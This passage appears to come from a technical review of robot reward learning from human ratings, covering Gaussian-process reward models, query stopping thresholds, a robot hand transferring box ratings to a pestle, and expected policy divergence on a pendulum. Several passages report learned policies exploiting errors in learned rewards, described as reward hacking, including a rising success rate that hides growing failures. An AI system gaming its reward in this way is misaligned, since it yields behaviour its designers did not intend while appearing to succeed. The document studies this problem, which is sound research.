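where √β is the typical error in a rating and λ is a threshold that the designer sets. The purpose is to avoid wasting queries on apparent improvements that are small enough to be rating errors. The algorithm tables in both papers print σ(o)/β instead, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because that ratio depends on the units. If the typical error is 20 points, β is 400, and a threshold of 1.1 would require a standard deviation of 440 points. Dividing all the ratings by 1000 would lower the requirement to the equivalent of 0.44 points, although nothing about the task had changed.

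The two papers differ on whether σ includes the noise of a new rating, which also affects how strict the test is. If σ includes this noise, an outcome passes when its latent standard deviation exceeds √(λ² − 1) √β. The table compares the two readings.

| λ | Latent standard deviation required if σ excludes noise | Latent standard deviation required if σ includes noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.10√β | 0.46√β |
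| 1.3 | 1.30√β | 0.83√β |
| 1.5 | 1.50√β | 1.12√β |
| 2 | 2.00√β | 1.73√β |
| 3 | 3.00√β | 2.83√β |
| 5 | 5.00√β | 4.90√β |

The choice of formula makes little difference at λ = 3, the value Daniel and colleagues later used on the real hand, but at λ = 1.1 it changes the uncertainty required for a query by more than a factor of two. With rating errors of 20 points, the robot would ask about outcomes whose latent reward is uncertain by more than 9 points under one formula and more than 22 under the other. The papers report the same results for this experiment, so at most one of the formulas describes the software. A later formula in the journal version subtracts √β from σ to remove the rater's error, which suggests that σ included it.

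A high threshold can also stop the queries permanently. The latent standard deviation never exceeds θ₀, the model's uncertainty before any ratings. With λ = 3, even a completely unfamiliar outcome does not trigger a query unless θ₀ is at least about three times √β. The software estimates θ₀ and β from the ratings, and a few inconsistent scores at the start could lead it to fit a large β. The robot would then stop asking for the ratings needed to correct the estimate.

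### The arm and its programmed rater

The simulated arm moves in a plane and has five links connected by rotary joints. A dynamic movement primitive generates the path of each joint. It works like a damped spring that pulls the joint to a goal position, with an extra force that shapes the path and fades out over time. This force is a weighted sum of 20 basis functions for each joint, so there are 100 weights to learn.

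The arm's task was to bring its tip to a target. The true reward was

R = 1000 − 100 ‖p_r − p_g‖,

where p_r is the position of the tip and p_g the position of the target. A perfect reach earns 1000, and each unit of distance costs 100. The programmed rater returned this reward plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20, equivalent to misjudging the distance by 0.2 units. Whether people rate this accurately is a separate question, and the noise matches the Gaussian process's own assumption about errors exactly.

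Daniel and colleagues described outcomes in terms of the arm's five joints, so the reward model had to learn which combinations of joint angles bring the tip near the target. This made the problem harder than using the distance to the target as the feature, which would have required the model to learn only a straight line. The arm can reach the same point in many ways, so good outcomes may lie far apart with worse ones between them. The researchers ran each setting ten times.

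### How many ratings the arm needed

Runs lasted about 800 rollouts. As a baseline, Daniel and colleagues ran plain REPS with a rating for every rollout. The reward models needed far fewer ratings. The paper plots the number of ratings as curves, on a scale that goes up to 150, and its text gives only the ranking. The upper confidence bound led to especially many ratings and probability of improvement to the fewest. The final rewards differed little, although probability of improvement had the lowest.

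The formula for the upper confidence bound helps explain why it used so many ratings. With five features and δ = 0.1, it adds 5.3 standard deviations to the predicted reward after ten ratings and 6.5 after fifty, so unfamiliar outcomes keep scoring highly for a long time. *Portfolio Allocation for Bayesian Optimization* (2010), which introduced GP-Hedge, reports a similar problem on test functions with 40 inputs, where the upper confidence bound did poorly because most of the space remained uncertain even after hundreds of evaluations. The same paper found that probability of improvement had trouble exploring once it had settled on one peak, though this did little harm on the arm.

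Daniel and colleagues did not compare against a robot that chose its queries at random. The experiment therefore shows that a few ratings are enough, but not how much the acquisition functions contributed.

Choosing queries by expected improvement may not help much on its own. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) trained Gaussian process reward models on simulated ratings of short clips in which a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. They measured how far the trained policy fell short of one trained on the true reward. After 20 ratings of a swimming robot, the shortfall was 12.0 with expected improvement and 11.8 with random queries. For a walking robot, it was 17.5 with expected improvement and 15 with random queries. Their method, which chooses queries that help to decide between promising policies,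 reduced the shortfall to 2.4 for the swimming robot and 2.2 for the walking robot. They explain that expected improvement ignores which parts of the reward matter for the policy.

This result probably overstates the problem for the five-joint arm. Lindner and colleagues took their clips from a fixed exploration policy that moved along the whole corridor, so many showed behaviour that a good policy would never produce. Daniel and colleagues took candidates from the current policy's latest batch, so even a random query would be about behaviour the robot was likely to repeat.

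### Effects of the stopping rules

The threshold λ strongly affected the number of queries. Performance stayed stable up to λ = 1.3. Raising λ to 1.5 cut the queries by about half and affected performance only moderately, but performance began to degrade at λ = 2. With a threshold of a different order of magnitude, the arm failed to learn the task.

These results come from one task with a known noise level, so the best value of λ may well differ in other settings. For the real hand, Daniel and colleagues chose λ = 3, above the range where the simulated arm had performed well. This choice puts saving the rater's time ahead of the quality of the final policy, which is reasonable when each query also requires the robot to repeat a grasp.

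Sparse sampling did not have this drawback in the simulation. Combined with probability of improvement, it led to final performance as good as the conventional rule's, with considerably fewer ratings. This is probably because the learner can make up for a missed query in the next round, when the policy has produced new and usually better outcomes to ask about.

### A person in place of the formula

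To check the programmed rater, Daniel and colleagues also had a person rate the simulated arm by choosing a position on a vertical bar on the screen. The arm learned in much the same way. This supports using the programmed rater for the many repetitions in the other experiments, but it is a limited check on human error. Daniel and colleagues were again the raters, and they knew exactly how they had defined the reward. The person's errors may also have differed from the programmed rater's without changing the learning curves much, because the model averages over several ratings and policy search needs only a roughly correct ranking of the attempts.

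Daniel and colleagues also replaced REPS with a Bayesian policy gradient method, which uses a Gaussian process to estimate the direction in which to change the policy. They tested it on a simpler task with 20 control parameters, where the movement had to pass through a given point. The robot learned the task with either method, so the reward model does not depend on REPS.

### Skipping the outcomes

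A simpler design would omit the policy search and use Bayesian optimisation to choose the arm's 100 weights directly. The Gaussian process would then predict the reward from those weights instead of from five features, and the person would have to rate every attempt. Daniel and colleagues compared the two methods, using probability of improvement as the acquisition function in both. Direct Bayesian optimisation did not find a good solution within 50 ratings, and the arm that learned a reward model performed significantly better after the same number (p < 0.05).

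The number of inputs matters so much because a difference in any input lowers the correlation that the kernel assigns to two attempts' rewards. Suppose two attempts differ by half a length scale in every input. With five inputs, their rewards have a correlation of 0.54, so a rating of one is quite useful for predicting the other. With 100 inputs, the correlation is about 0.000004, and 50 ratings are almost no help in predicting the reward of nearly any new attempt.

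The comparison counts ratings, however, not rollouts. After 50 ratings, direct Bayesian optimisation had made only 50 rollouts, whereas the arm with the learned reward had also practised on many that nobody rated. Counting ratings is right if the person's time is the main constraint, but the comparison would be less favourable to the learned reward if the robot's time mattered most.

### Ratings against demonstrations

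Daniel and colleagues also compared learning from ratings with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which can tolerate imperfect examples because it assumes that a demonstrator chooses better trajectories more often, but not always. The task was to move through one or two given points, again with 20 control parameters. The demonstrations were slightly imperfect and passed within 0.1 units of the points. The table gives the mean reward, with its standard deviation, of the best policy that each method reached. An interaction is one rating when learning from ratings and one whole demonstration in inverse reinforcement learning.

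| Task and method | 5 interactions | 10 interactions | 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point, ratings | 995.2 ± 2.5 | 999.2 ± 0.3 | 999.2 ± 0.3 |
| One point, demonstrations | 983 ± 3.3 | 977.3 ± 6.3 | 984 ± 3.0 |
| Two points, ratings | 970.7 ± 13.1 | 998 ± 1.1 | 999.1 ± 0.2 |
| Two points, demonstrations | 994.1 ± 1.9 | 996 ± 0.5 | 996 ± 0.6 |

Ratings did better than demonstrations in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the task with two points and five interactions, where the mean reward was 970.7 for ratings and 994.1 for demonstrations. This may be because a single demonstration that passes close to both points almost solves the task, while with ratings the model has to work out from five noisy numbers that two places matter. With ten interactions, ratings did at least as well as demonstrations.

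More demonstrations hardly helped in the task with one point, where the reward was 983 after five and 984 after twenty. Flaws in the demonstrations may have limited the reward, so that adding more of the same quality could not raise it further. Ratings don't have this limit because they don't depend on the person's skill at the task. The differences after twenty interactions are small, though. If these tasks used the same scale as the reaching task, the gap between 999.1 and 996 would correspond to 0.03 units of distance.

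## A robot hand that reuses ratings of one object to grasp another

The simulated arm had a known reward formula, so its designers could check what it had learned. No such formula exists for a good grasp. Daniel and colleagues trained a real robot hand with a person's ratings as the only source of reward. They then reused the ratings of its grasps on a cardboard box to teach it to pick up a wooden pestle.

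### Three trials with the cardboard box

The five-fingered hand was mounted on an arm with seven joints. The robot had no camera and could not detect where its fingers touched the cardboard, so the reward model received only the fingertip forces. The person rated grasps from −1000 to 1000. Each of the three trials had ten batches of 15 rollouts. The robot chose its queries by probability of improvement, with the uncertainty threshold λ set to 3.

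The researchers also needed a way to tell whether the hand had learned. The predicted reward was no use for this, because policy search pushes it up whether or not the prediction is right. After the experiments, they therefore graded the grasps on a separate scale:

- −1 if the hand didn't lift the object, or if the object slipped under a slight disturbance
- 0 if the grasp was stable but the object lost its intended orientation
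- 1 if the grasp was stable and the object kept its orientation.

These grades played no part in training. The hand learned a successful grasp of the 350-gram box in all three trials.

| Trial | Ratings requested | Share of the 150 rollouts | Course of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4% | Learned a successful grasp |
| 2 | 12 | 8% | Learned a successful grasp |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | Improved quickly, lost the use of a thumb joint, then learned a different grasp |

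The researchers used the same scale to grade grasps learned with their own formula, which rewarded a certain total force. By the end of the first two trials with this formula, the hand picked up the box reliably. In the third, it succeeded in ten of the last 15 grasps, and the researchers expected it to become reliable with more practice. But even reliable grasps earned a grade of 0 because the box did not keep its orientation.

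The formula and the reward model used the same fingertip forces. If the ratings taught the hand to keep the box straight, those forces must have contained some information about orientation that their total leaves out. For example, if the thumb and index finger each press with 5 newtons and the other fingers don't touch the box, it can pivot between the two contacts. If the thumb presses with 5 newtons and the other four fingers with 1.25 newtons each, the extra contacts resist the rotation. Both grasps have a total force of 10 newtons, so the formula can't distinguish them, but a Gaussian process can predict a different reward for each.

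The grades for the formula also fell slightly during training. Policy search was optimizing for a certain total force rather than a good grade, and a grasp can get closer to that total while getting worse.

### A broken thumb

In the third trial, performance dropped after about 80 rollouts because the outermost joint of the thumb had malfunctioned. The hand could no longer reproduce the forces that had received high ratings, so the robot had to find another way to hold the box. Its requests for ratings rose sharply at the same time because, according to Daniel and colleagues, the damaged hand produced outcomes in a region where the model had no data.

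To see how this affects the uncertainty test, suppose the model's standard deviation before any ratings is 600 points and the typical rating error is 100 points. With λ = 3, a query then requires a standard deviation of about 300. After the person has rated one grasp, the latent standard deviation is about 99 points for a grasp with the same forces, 295 for one half a length scale away, and 481 for one a full length scale away. A fault that shifts the forces by much more than half a length scale from every rated grasp therefore passes the test.

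Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, though. Under the published stopping rule, probability of improvement never leads to a query about a grasp predicted to be worse than the best rated one, however uncertain the prediction. Either the model must have predicted high rewards for some of the new grasps, or the software had dropped the old rated grasps from the candidates. Daniel and colleagues don't report which. High uncertainty alone may not trigger a query, so anyone who wants a robot to ask for help after a fault should test whether it does.

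The recovery is good evidence that the method can adapt while a person is available to give ratings. The 27 ratings in this trial include those used to relearn the task with a damaged hand, as well as those used to learn to grasp the box in the first place.

### From the box to the pestle

For the transfer test, the researchers started a new trial with the wooden pestle. They loaded the six ratings from the first box trial into the reward model and allowed no further queries, so the reward for the pestle came entirely from ratings of the box. The hand learned to grasp the pestle reliably.

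The same joint settings produce different forces on a round pestle than on a flat box, so the policy has to learn new settings for the pestle. But the reward model receives only the forces, so it can stay the same if the forces that made a good grasp on the box also make a good grasp on the pestle. Daniel and colleagues report that the hand had to learn different joint configurations that achieved similar finger forces.

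A model that predicted reward directly from the 15 joint settings would have been much less useful here. It would have predicted a high reward for the hand shape that fitted the box, even when that shape closed beside the pestle and gripped nothing.

The reward model also doesn't have to be right about every possible grasp of the pestle. Far from the rated outcomes, its prediction returns to zero, the middle of the rating scale. If the six ratings included both failures and successes, policy search would favour unfamiliar forces over those that had failed, and successful forces over both. It would find a good grasp as long as the hand could produce the successful forces on the pestle and those forces held it.

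### When old ratings still apply

The new task must have the same features as the original task. A two-fingered gripper gives two forces, but the model takes five, one per finger. Filling the missing entries with zeros would describe a five-fingered hand grasping with three fingers idle, which is a different kind of grasp.

Grasps with the same force features must also deserve the same score. This condition fails for a paper cup, because forces that hold a box full of metal securely would crush the cup. It can also fail if a torque sensor is badly calibrated, because the same force reading would then correspond to a different actual force.

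Finally, the outcomes of the new task must overlap with those the person rated. An iron pestle may need a much firmer grip than any grasp in the box trial, in which case the ratings contain no information about the grasps that matter. Something similar happened in the third box trial, when the damaged thumb prevented the robot from applying the highly rated forces. The robot could ask for new ratings in that trial, but not in the pestle trial.

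The variance of a Gaussian process is high when a grasp's outcome is far from those already rated, but it does not rise when the same outcome deserves a different rating on a new object. Suppose the outcome is a single grip force and the person has rated three grasps of a box: −800 at 4 newtons, 200 at 7 and 800 at 10. We set the length scale to 3 newtons, the standard deviation before any ratings to 800 and the typical rating error to 100. The table shows this model's predictions for grasps of other objects, along with ratings a person might give.

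| Object | Grip force | Predicted reward | Standard deviation of the latent reward | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pestle | 9 newtons | 724 | 129 | About 700, a secure grasp |
| Iron pestle | 20 newtons | 2 | 800 | About 700, a secure grasp |
| Paper cup | 9 newtons | 724 | 129 | −1000, a crushed cup |

The prediction for the iron pestle is wrong, but its standard deviation is as large as it was before the first rating. This standard deviation is eight times the typical rating error, so the grasp would easily pass the uncertainty test. The prediction for the paper cup is wrong by more than 1,700 points, but its standard deviation is only 129. The object is not one of the model's inputs, so the model has to give the cup and the wooden pestle identical predictions.

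Asking for a rating of the cup would expose the problem but not solve it. If the person gives the crushed cup −1000, the predicted reward at 9 newtons drops from 724 to about −355 with the other settings unchanged, which is far too low for the wooden pestle and still too high for the cup. When the software refits the noise variance, it may also treat the conflict as a careless rating. It would be better to add a feature that distinguishes the objects, such as stiffness. The model could then learn that a firm grip is good for stiff objects and bad for soft ones, but it would need ratings of both.

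Uncertainty would have had little effect in the pestle trial, because policy search uses only the mean prediction and the researchers had switched off the queries that a high variance might have triggered. They could still have logged the variance of each grasp to see whether the hand returned to familiar forces or happened to find a good grasp elsewhere.

### The strength of the pestle result

The transfer test consists of one run. Daniel and colleagues describe the pestle as similar to the box in dimensions but different in shape. The pestle is 18 centimetres long and 3 to 4.5 centimetres thick, while the box measures 7.5 by 5.5 by 2 centimetres, so the similarity must be in the width the fingers had to span. The papers don't give the pestle's weight, but solid wood of that size would weigh roughly 120 to 160 grams, less than half as much as the box. Wood also doesn't crush like cardboard.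 A grip firm enough for the box should therefore hold the pestle with some margin, which makes this a fairly easy test.

The pestle test also lacks a comparison with training on the hand-written formula or on fresh ratings of the pestle. The formula depends only on total force, so it too could have trained the hand on the pestle without new ratings, and it had already taught the hand to lift the box. Training on the ratings had the advantage that the box kept its orientation, but the researchers describe the pestle grasps only as reliable and robust and don't report in the text how often the pestle kept its orientation. The two comparisons would have shown how much the old ratings contributed and how much accuracy they lost on the new object.

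The raters on the real robot were the researchers themselves, who knew which forces the model could use. Other people might score grasps less consistently, or by qualities that the forces don't reflect. The threshold of λ = 3 is another reason for doubt, because a higher threshold leaves fewer ratings to reuse, and the simulated arm had already begun to perform worse at λ = 2. Six ratings were evidently enough for this pestle, but the gaps between them would probably have mattered for an object that needed a slightly different pattern of forces. Daniel and colleagues narrowed their claim between the two papers, perhaps for such reasons. In 2014 they wrote that the reward model can serve for "(reasonably) different objects", and in the journal version they wrote of "other similar objects".

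A successful policy doesn't prove that the reward model was accurate, either. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted reward models by regression in simple simulated grid worlds and then changed the environment. Adding a second goal distorted the predicted rewards, but an agent trained on them still behaved well. When an object that destroyed the goal was added, the learned reward would have led the agent straight to that object, and the agent would have earned nothing. *Position* (2026) checks reward models more directly by having people compare pairs of real-robot rollouts and measuring how well a model's ranking agrees with theirs. For the pestle, this check would have shown whether the model could tell good grasps from mediocre ones or only guided the search in a workable direction.

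Still, training a new policy against a fixed reward is a harder test than the usual one, and the hand passed it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this kind of retraining in simulation, with neural networks that learned from programmed comparisons. In HalfCheetah, a running task, more practice between rounds of feedback improved the original policy, but policies trained from scratch on the resulting rewards did worse. They suspect that the feedback concentrated on good behaviour and contained too little about the poor behaviour that a new policy starts with.

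The box ratings carry a similar risk, because probability of improvement favours grasps that look better than the best one so far. McKinney and colleagues found that neural networks can predict spuriously high rewards for unfamiliar behaviour, which draw the new policy towards that behaviour. In one grid world, averaging five networks reduced these false peaks, and every new policy did at least as well as the original. With a single network, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse. A Gaussian process can also predict too high a reward just beyond its data, but it can't produce a peak far from the data, where its predictions return to zero.

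Longer training gives a policy more time to find such errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new policies trained on repaired rewards came close to the optimum in three simulated environments. In a glucose-monitoring task, however, performance worsened when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The pestle trial lasted only about as long as the box trials, so a similar decline with longer training remains possible.

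### Later tests on new objects and robots

Nobody seems to have repeated the pestle experiment with a Gaussian process, more objects and independent raters. Later tests mostly use neural networks that evaluate video, and many of these networks learn from demonstrations or comparisons instead of ratings.

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, asked people to draw a curve of the robot's progress over each video. They trained a reward model on these curves and used its predictions to train a robot arm. The arm lifted familiar blocks in 80% of attempts and new objects in 50%. For stacking, the figures were 60% and 40%. These figures measure how well a trained policy handles new objects, so they don't show whether the reward model could train a new policy on them. Early policies often exploited mistakes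 in the predicted reward. People corrected these mistakes by annotating the episodes where they occurred, usually over two or three rounds, but this wasn't possible in the pestle trial.

The closest later counterpart to that trial is in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026). Its reward model is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes video and text as input. It predicts a score from 1 to 5 given the video of a whole episode and the instruction. Part of the training data came from people who had rated robot rollouts from 0 to 100. The rest consisted of successful demonstrations and artificial failures made by cutting the videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not carried out.

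Lee and colleagues used the larger of two such models, without further training, as the reward for a real robot arm on two tasks absent from the model's training data. For comparison, they trained the arm with a person judging each episode a success or failure. The table gives the success rate over 20 attempts per task.

| Source of reward | Placing a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
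| None (policy before this training) | 5% | 10% |
| Learned reward model | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The learned reward transferred well enough to be useful. It did worse than a person on both tasks, although 20 attempts are too few to measure the gap precisely. The pestle trial did not include this comparison with fresh human judgements.

Human ratings from one type of robot were not enough to teach the model to recognise failure on others. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller version of the model on the human-rated rollouts, which all came from one type of robot, and on successful demonstrations from other robots, but without the artificial failures. Its average error was 0.797 points on new rollouts from the rated robot and 1.450 on the full benchmark, which covers 14 types of robot. With the artificial failures included, the errors were 0.806 and 0.845. Some of the improvement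 on the full benchmark probably reflects the design of the test, since the benchmark contains artificial failures of the same kinds, but the gap is large.

These models can see the object, but they still have trouble when the meaning changes. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a video in which a robot was told to put an onion in a pot but instead put an egg on the pot and left the onion on the table. The correct score was 1, but Lee and colleagues' two models gave it 4 and 5, presumably because the movement looked like a competent placement.

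Policy search can reinforce this kind of mistake. In *CriticHack* (2026), simulated robots learned from fixed visual reward models in tasks that included a distracting wrong object. One task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that training against a fixed learned reward can increase both the number of successes and the number of failures with the wrong object, so a rising success rate can hide the growing effect of a fault in the reward.

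Better features help here, as they do with fingertip forces. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) learned rewards from demonstrations using features meant to stay the same when the scene changes. The researchers reused the rewards on two simulated tasks with new positions, camera angles and objects. Policies trained on them achieved high success rates, while the competing reward models failed badly because the images looked different. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trained a reward model on opening doors and on opening and closing drawers. That model worked for training a simulated robot to close a window, about as well as a model trained on the window itself.

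No choice of features guarantees a warning when essential information is missing. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, including cases where the camera view did not show whether the task had succeeded. None of the models signalled that the view was insufficient. The variance of a Gaussian process would also give no warning if a box tilted without changing the fingertip forces, because it measures distance only in the features the engineer chose.

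## A pendulum swing-up that asks only for ratings likely to change the policy

Probability of improvement and the other standard acquisition functions score a query by what it could reveal about high rewards, and their scores don't depend on the policy. They may therefore select outcomes that the policy no longer produces, which is why Daniel and colleagues allowed queries only about the latest batch on the five-joint arm.

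Their 2015 journal paper proposes an acquisition function called expected policy divergence, which estimates how much a rating would change the next policy. The robot asks for the rating only if the expected change is large enough.

### Imagining a rating

After each batch of rollouts, the software updates the policy with the current reward model. Call the result π̃. For each candidate outcome, it then goes through these steps:

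1. It imagines a rating that the person might plausibly give.
2. It adds this rating to the data and recalculates the predicted rewards of the batch.
3. It repeats the policy update with the new predictions, which produces a second policy, π*.
4. It measures how far π* is from π̃.
5. It does the same for other plausible ratings and averages the results.

Both updates start from the same policy and use the same rollouts, so any difference between them must come from the imagined rating. The robot doesn't have to move during this comparison.

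The measure in step 4 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π*‖π̃), which REPS also uses to limit the size of its policy updates. The divergence is zero if the imagined rating leaves the policy unchanged.

The average over every possible rating generally can't be computed exactly, and estimating it from many random ratings would be slow because each one requires a new fit and a new policy update. Daniel and colleagues use just two imagined ratings, μ + σ and μ − σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's prediction. Weighted equally, these two points have the same mean and variance as the predicted distribution. The unscented transform, the method these "sigma points" come from, would normally include μ as a third. But a rating equal to μ leaves all the predicted rewards unchanged if the hyperparameters stay fixed, so the policy also stays the same and the third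 point would contribute a divergence of zero for every candidate.

The divergence between two Gaussian policies has an exact formula, but Daniel and colleagues warn that it can become numerically unstable with more than about 20 control parameters. The arm has 100, and a full Gaussian distribution over 100 parameters has 5,050 variances and covariances to estimate. They therefore suggest comparing the weights that policy search gives to the rollouts before it fits the new distribution:

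KL(π*‖π̃) ≈ Σᵢ γᵢ* log(γᵢ*/γ̃ᵢ).

Here γ̃ᵢ is the weight of rollout i without the imagined rating, and γᵢ* is its weight with that rating. This needs only one number per rollout, however many joints the robot has. It is also cruder, because shifting weight between two rollouts with almost the same control parameters counts as a change even though the fitted policy barely changes.

### The calculation for one grasp

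We can extend the worked example with two rated grasps to show the whole procedure. The person rated outcome 1 at −0.5 and outcome 2 at 0.8, and the latest batch contains outcomes 1.5, 2 and 2.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, we fix the REPS parameter η at 0.5, so each weight is proportional to exp(R/0.5). The candidate is outcome 2.5, with a predicted reward of 0.84 and a latent standard deviation of 0.51. The two imagined ratings are one standard deviation above and below the prediction, at 1.35 and 0.33.

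| Outcome | Predicted reward: now | After 1.35 | After 0.33 | Weight: now | After 1.35 | After 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 2.5 | 0.84 | 1.21 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

A high rating would push the policy further towards outcome 2.5, while a low one would make outcome 2 the best in the batch. The divergences are 0.038 and 0.045, which average 0.042. The next table compares this candidate with three others, two of which are unrated outcomes from earlier batches.

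| Candidate | Batch | Latent standard deviation | Upper confidence bound | Expected policy divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Latest | 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.008 |
| 2.5 | Latest | 0.51 | 2.48 | 0.042 |
| 4 | Earlier | 0.99 | 3.37 | 0.017 |
| 6 | Earlier | 1.00 | 3.23 | 0.000 |

The upper confidence bound favours the two old outcomes because they are so uncertain, while expected policy divergence favours outcome 2.5. Rating outcome 4 would still have some effect on the policy, since the kernel carries part of that rating to outcome 2.5, but rating outcome 6 would have almost none.

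The robot requests a rating if the expected divergence reaches a threshold, κ. With κ = 0.02, the value Daniel and colleagues used for the arm, only outcome 2.5 would qualify. They used 0.001 for a simulated pendulum and 0.005 for a real one, so κ needs tuning for each task, as λ does for probability of improvement. The right value also depends on the step limit of the policy search. A strict limit keeps both updated policies close to the old one, and therefore to each other, so a threshold that worked with larger steps may never trigger a request.

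### Rating error in the imagined scores

In the journal paper's formula, σ includes the error of a new rating. To keep this error out of the imagined ratings, Daniel and colleagues suggest replacing σ with σ − √β. But independent errors add as variances, so β should be subtracted from σ² instead. If the latent reward has a standard deviation of 40 points and the rating error one of 30, a new rating has a standard deviation of √(40² + 30²) = 50. Subtracting 30 from 50 leaves 20, half the correct value, while subtracting the variances gives √(50² − 30²) = 40. Olsthoorn gets this result more simply, with a variance formula that leaves out β.

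Probably nothing should be subtracted. When the software adds an imagined rating to the data, the Gaussian process treats it as noisy and moves its prediction only 64% of the way towards it in this case. A real rating would vary by 50 points and be discounted in the same way, so shrinking the imagined rating as well counts the noise twice. The table shows how far the prediction for the candidate moves under each approach, with a rating error of 30 points.

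| Latent standard deviation | Nothing subtracted | Variances subtracted | Standard deviations subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 32 | 26 | 13 |
| 300 | 299 | 297 | 269 |

A lower κ can't fully compensate for the paper's correction, because the correction doesn't reduce every change by the same proportion. It almost eliminates the effect of rating a familiar outcome but barely reduces the effect of rating an unfamiliar one. This probably did little harm in the experiments, where most outcomes were unfamiliar and the aim was to request few ratings. The correction would do more harm in software whose σ already excludes the rating error, because an outcome with a latent standard deviation equal to that error would get an expected divergence of exactly zero.

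### The five-joint arm with and without restrictions

Daniel and colleagues first compared expected policy divergence with probability of improvement on the simulated arm, keeping the restrictions on queries. They chose κ = 0.02 and λ = 1.1 so that the two methods would earn similar rewards, and found that expected policy divergence needed fewer ratings in total. It requested more ratings early on and stopped once the policy had converged, at around 400 rollouts, while probability of improvement kept requesting them after the arm had stopped improving.

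They then lifted the restrictions, so the robot could request a rating for any past outcome and no longer stopped when an already rated outcome had the highest value. Probability of improvement now needed almost twice as many ratings, even though the researchers had raised λ to 1.5, which had sharply reduced queries in their earlier tests. The number hardly changed for expected policy divergence. This is good evidence that expected policy divergence limits queries through its own calculation, without needing the heuristic restrictions. Both methods reached similar final rewards, but the additional ratings helped probability of improvement get there sooner.

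Another test on the arm compared ways of imagining the ratings. Using both sigma points or only the pessimistic rating, μ − σ, required the fewest queries. Using only the optimistic rating, μ + σ, required more queries for the same result. Ten random ratings per candidate also worked well but took more computation.

Matching the rewards makes the comparison fair, but only at one setting of the thresholds. Probability of improvement can also need fewer ratings if the designer accepts a slightly worse policy. A plot of final reward against number of ratings, over a range of κ and λ, would have shown how the methods compare at other settings.

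### Swinging up a pendulum

The second task was to swing a hanging pole upright with a motor at its pivot. The motor is too weak to lift the pole directly, so it must first swing the pole the other way to build up momentum. In the simulation, the pole was 0.5 metres long and weighed 10 kilograms, and the motor could exert 30 newton metres. (The paper describes the weight as evenly distributed, but gravity would then exert at most about 25 newton metres and the motor could lift the pole directly. The task as described makes sense if most of the weight was at the tip.)

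The reward model received a single feature,

φ₁ = −Σₜ (1 − cos(θₜ + π)),

where θₜ is the angle of the pole at time step t, measured from the hanging position. Each of the 250 time steps costs 2 while the pole hangs down, 1 while it is horizontal and nothing while it is upright. A good rollout therefore gets the pole up quickly and keeps it there.

The pole can swing up in either direction, and a single bell-shaped policy would tend to average the two. Daniel and colleagues used HiREPS, an extension of REPS that combines several alternative movements in one policy, and the robot learned both directions. Each batch had ten rollouts. Choosing which rollouts to rate by expected policy divergence led to slightly more reward than choosing by probability of improvement, with less than half as many ratings. The final rewards varied a lot between runs because some solutions swung past the upright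 position before settling there.

This was an easy test of reward learning because the programmed rater returned φ₁ plus noise. The Gaussian process had to learn only that the reward equals its one input, a much simpler relationship than on the five-joint arm. The two acquisition functions can still be compared, since both had the same advantage, but the result is little help in estimating how many ratings a person would have to give if the right features were less obvious.

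On the real robot, a person rated the swings, and the reward model used a second feature, the sum of the pole's kinetic and potential energy over the rollout. This feature helps early in training, when no attempt reaches the top. A rollout that first swings the pole in the opposite direction may get a similar value of φ₁ to one that just pushes against gravity, but it puts more energy into the pole and is much closer to a solution.

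Energy would be awkward to include in a hand-written reward. With too little, the pole never gets up, and with too much, it shoots past the top. The best total also depends on friction and on how long the swing takes, so an engineer would have to find the target by trial and error. If the person instead rates feeble and wild swings low and those in between high, the Gaussian process can fit a peak at the right energy without anyone knowing the number.

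A fitted reward could work even with a badly defined feature, as long as the feature varies consistently with the quality of the swing. For example, the printed formula for the energy leaves out gravity and makes the potential term largest when the pole hangs down, presumably because of a misprint. A hand-written reward using this formula would fail if its target assumed the correct one.

The robot learned to swing up the pole in all three trials, using an average of about eight ratings in runs of roughly 150 rollouts. In the third trial it found a different solution, with two preparatory swings instead of one. Daniel and colleagues were the raters again. The trials show that expected policy divergence works with human ratings. They didn't include probability of improvement, so the evidence that expected policy divergence is better than that older function comes only from the simulations.

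### A large change is not always an improvement

Expected policy divergence is high for ratings that would change the policy, whether or not the change would earn more reward. Suppose the pendulum can swing up equally well clockwise and anticlockwise. A rating that slightly favours one direction could shift the policy a long way towards it without earning the robot more reward. Lindner and colleagues make this criticism in general terms. Their own method selects queries to learn about differences in total reward between promising policies, so it would not use queries to choose between two equally good swings.

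Lindner and colleagues compared their method with expected policy divergence in simulated grids, where an agent had to find the most valuable object among randomly placed walls. Their method found better policies with the same number of queries. Expected policy divergence may perform better than this test suggests, however, because they implemented it with one optimistic imagined rating, the version that had needed more queries on the five-joint arm. They also found that it took too much computation to run on their larger simulated robots, where each imagined rating meant solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem. Daniel and colleagues avoid most of that computation because their policy update only reweights rollouts that the robot has already made.

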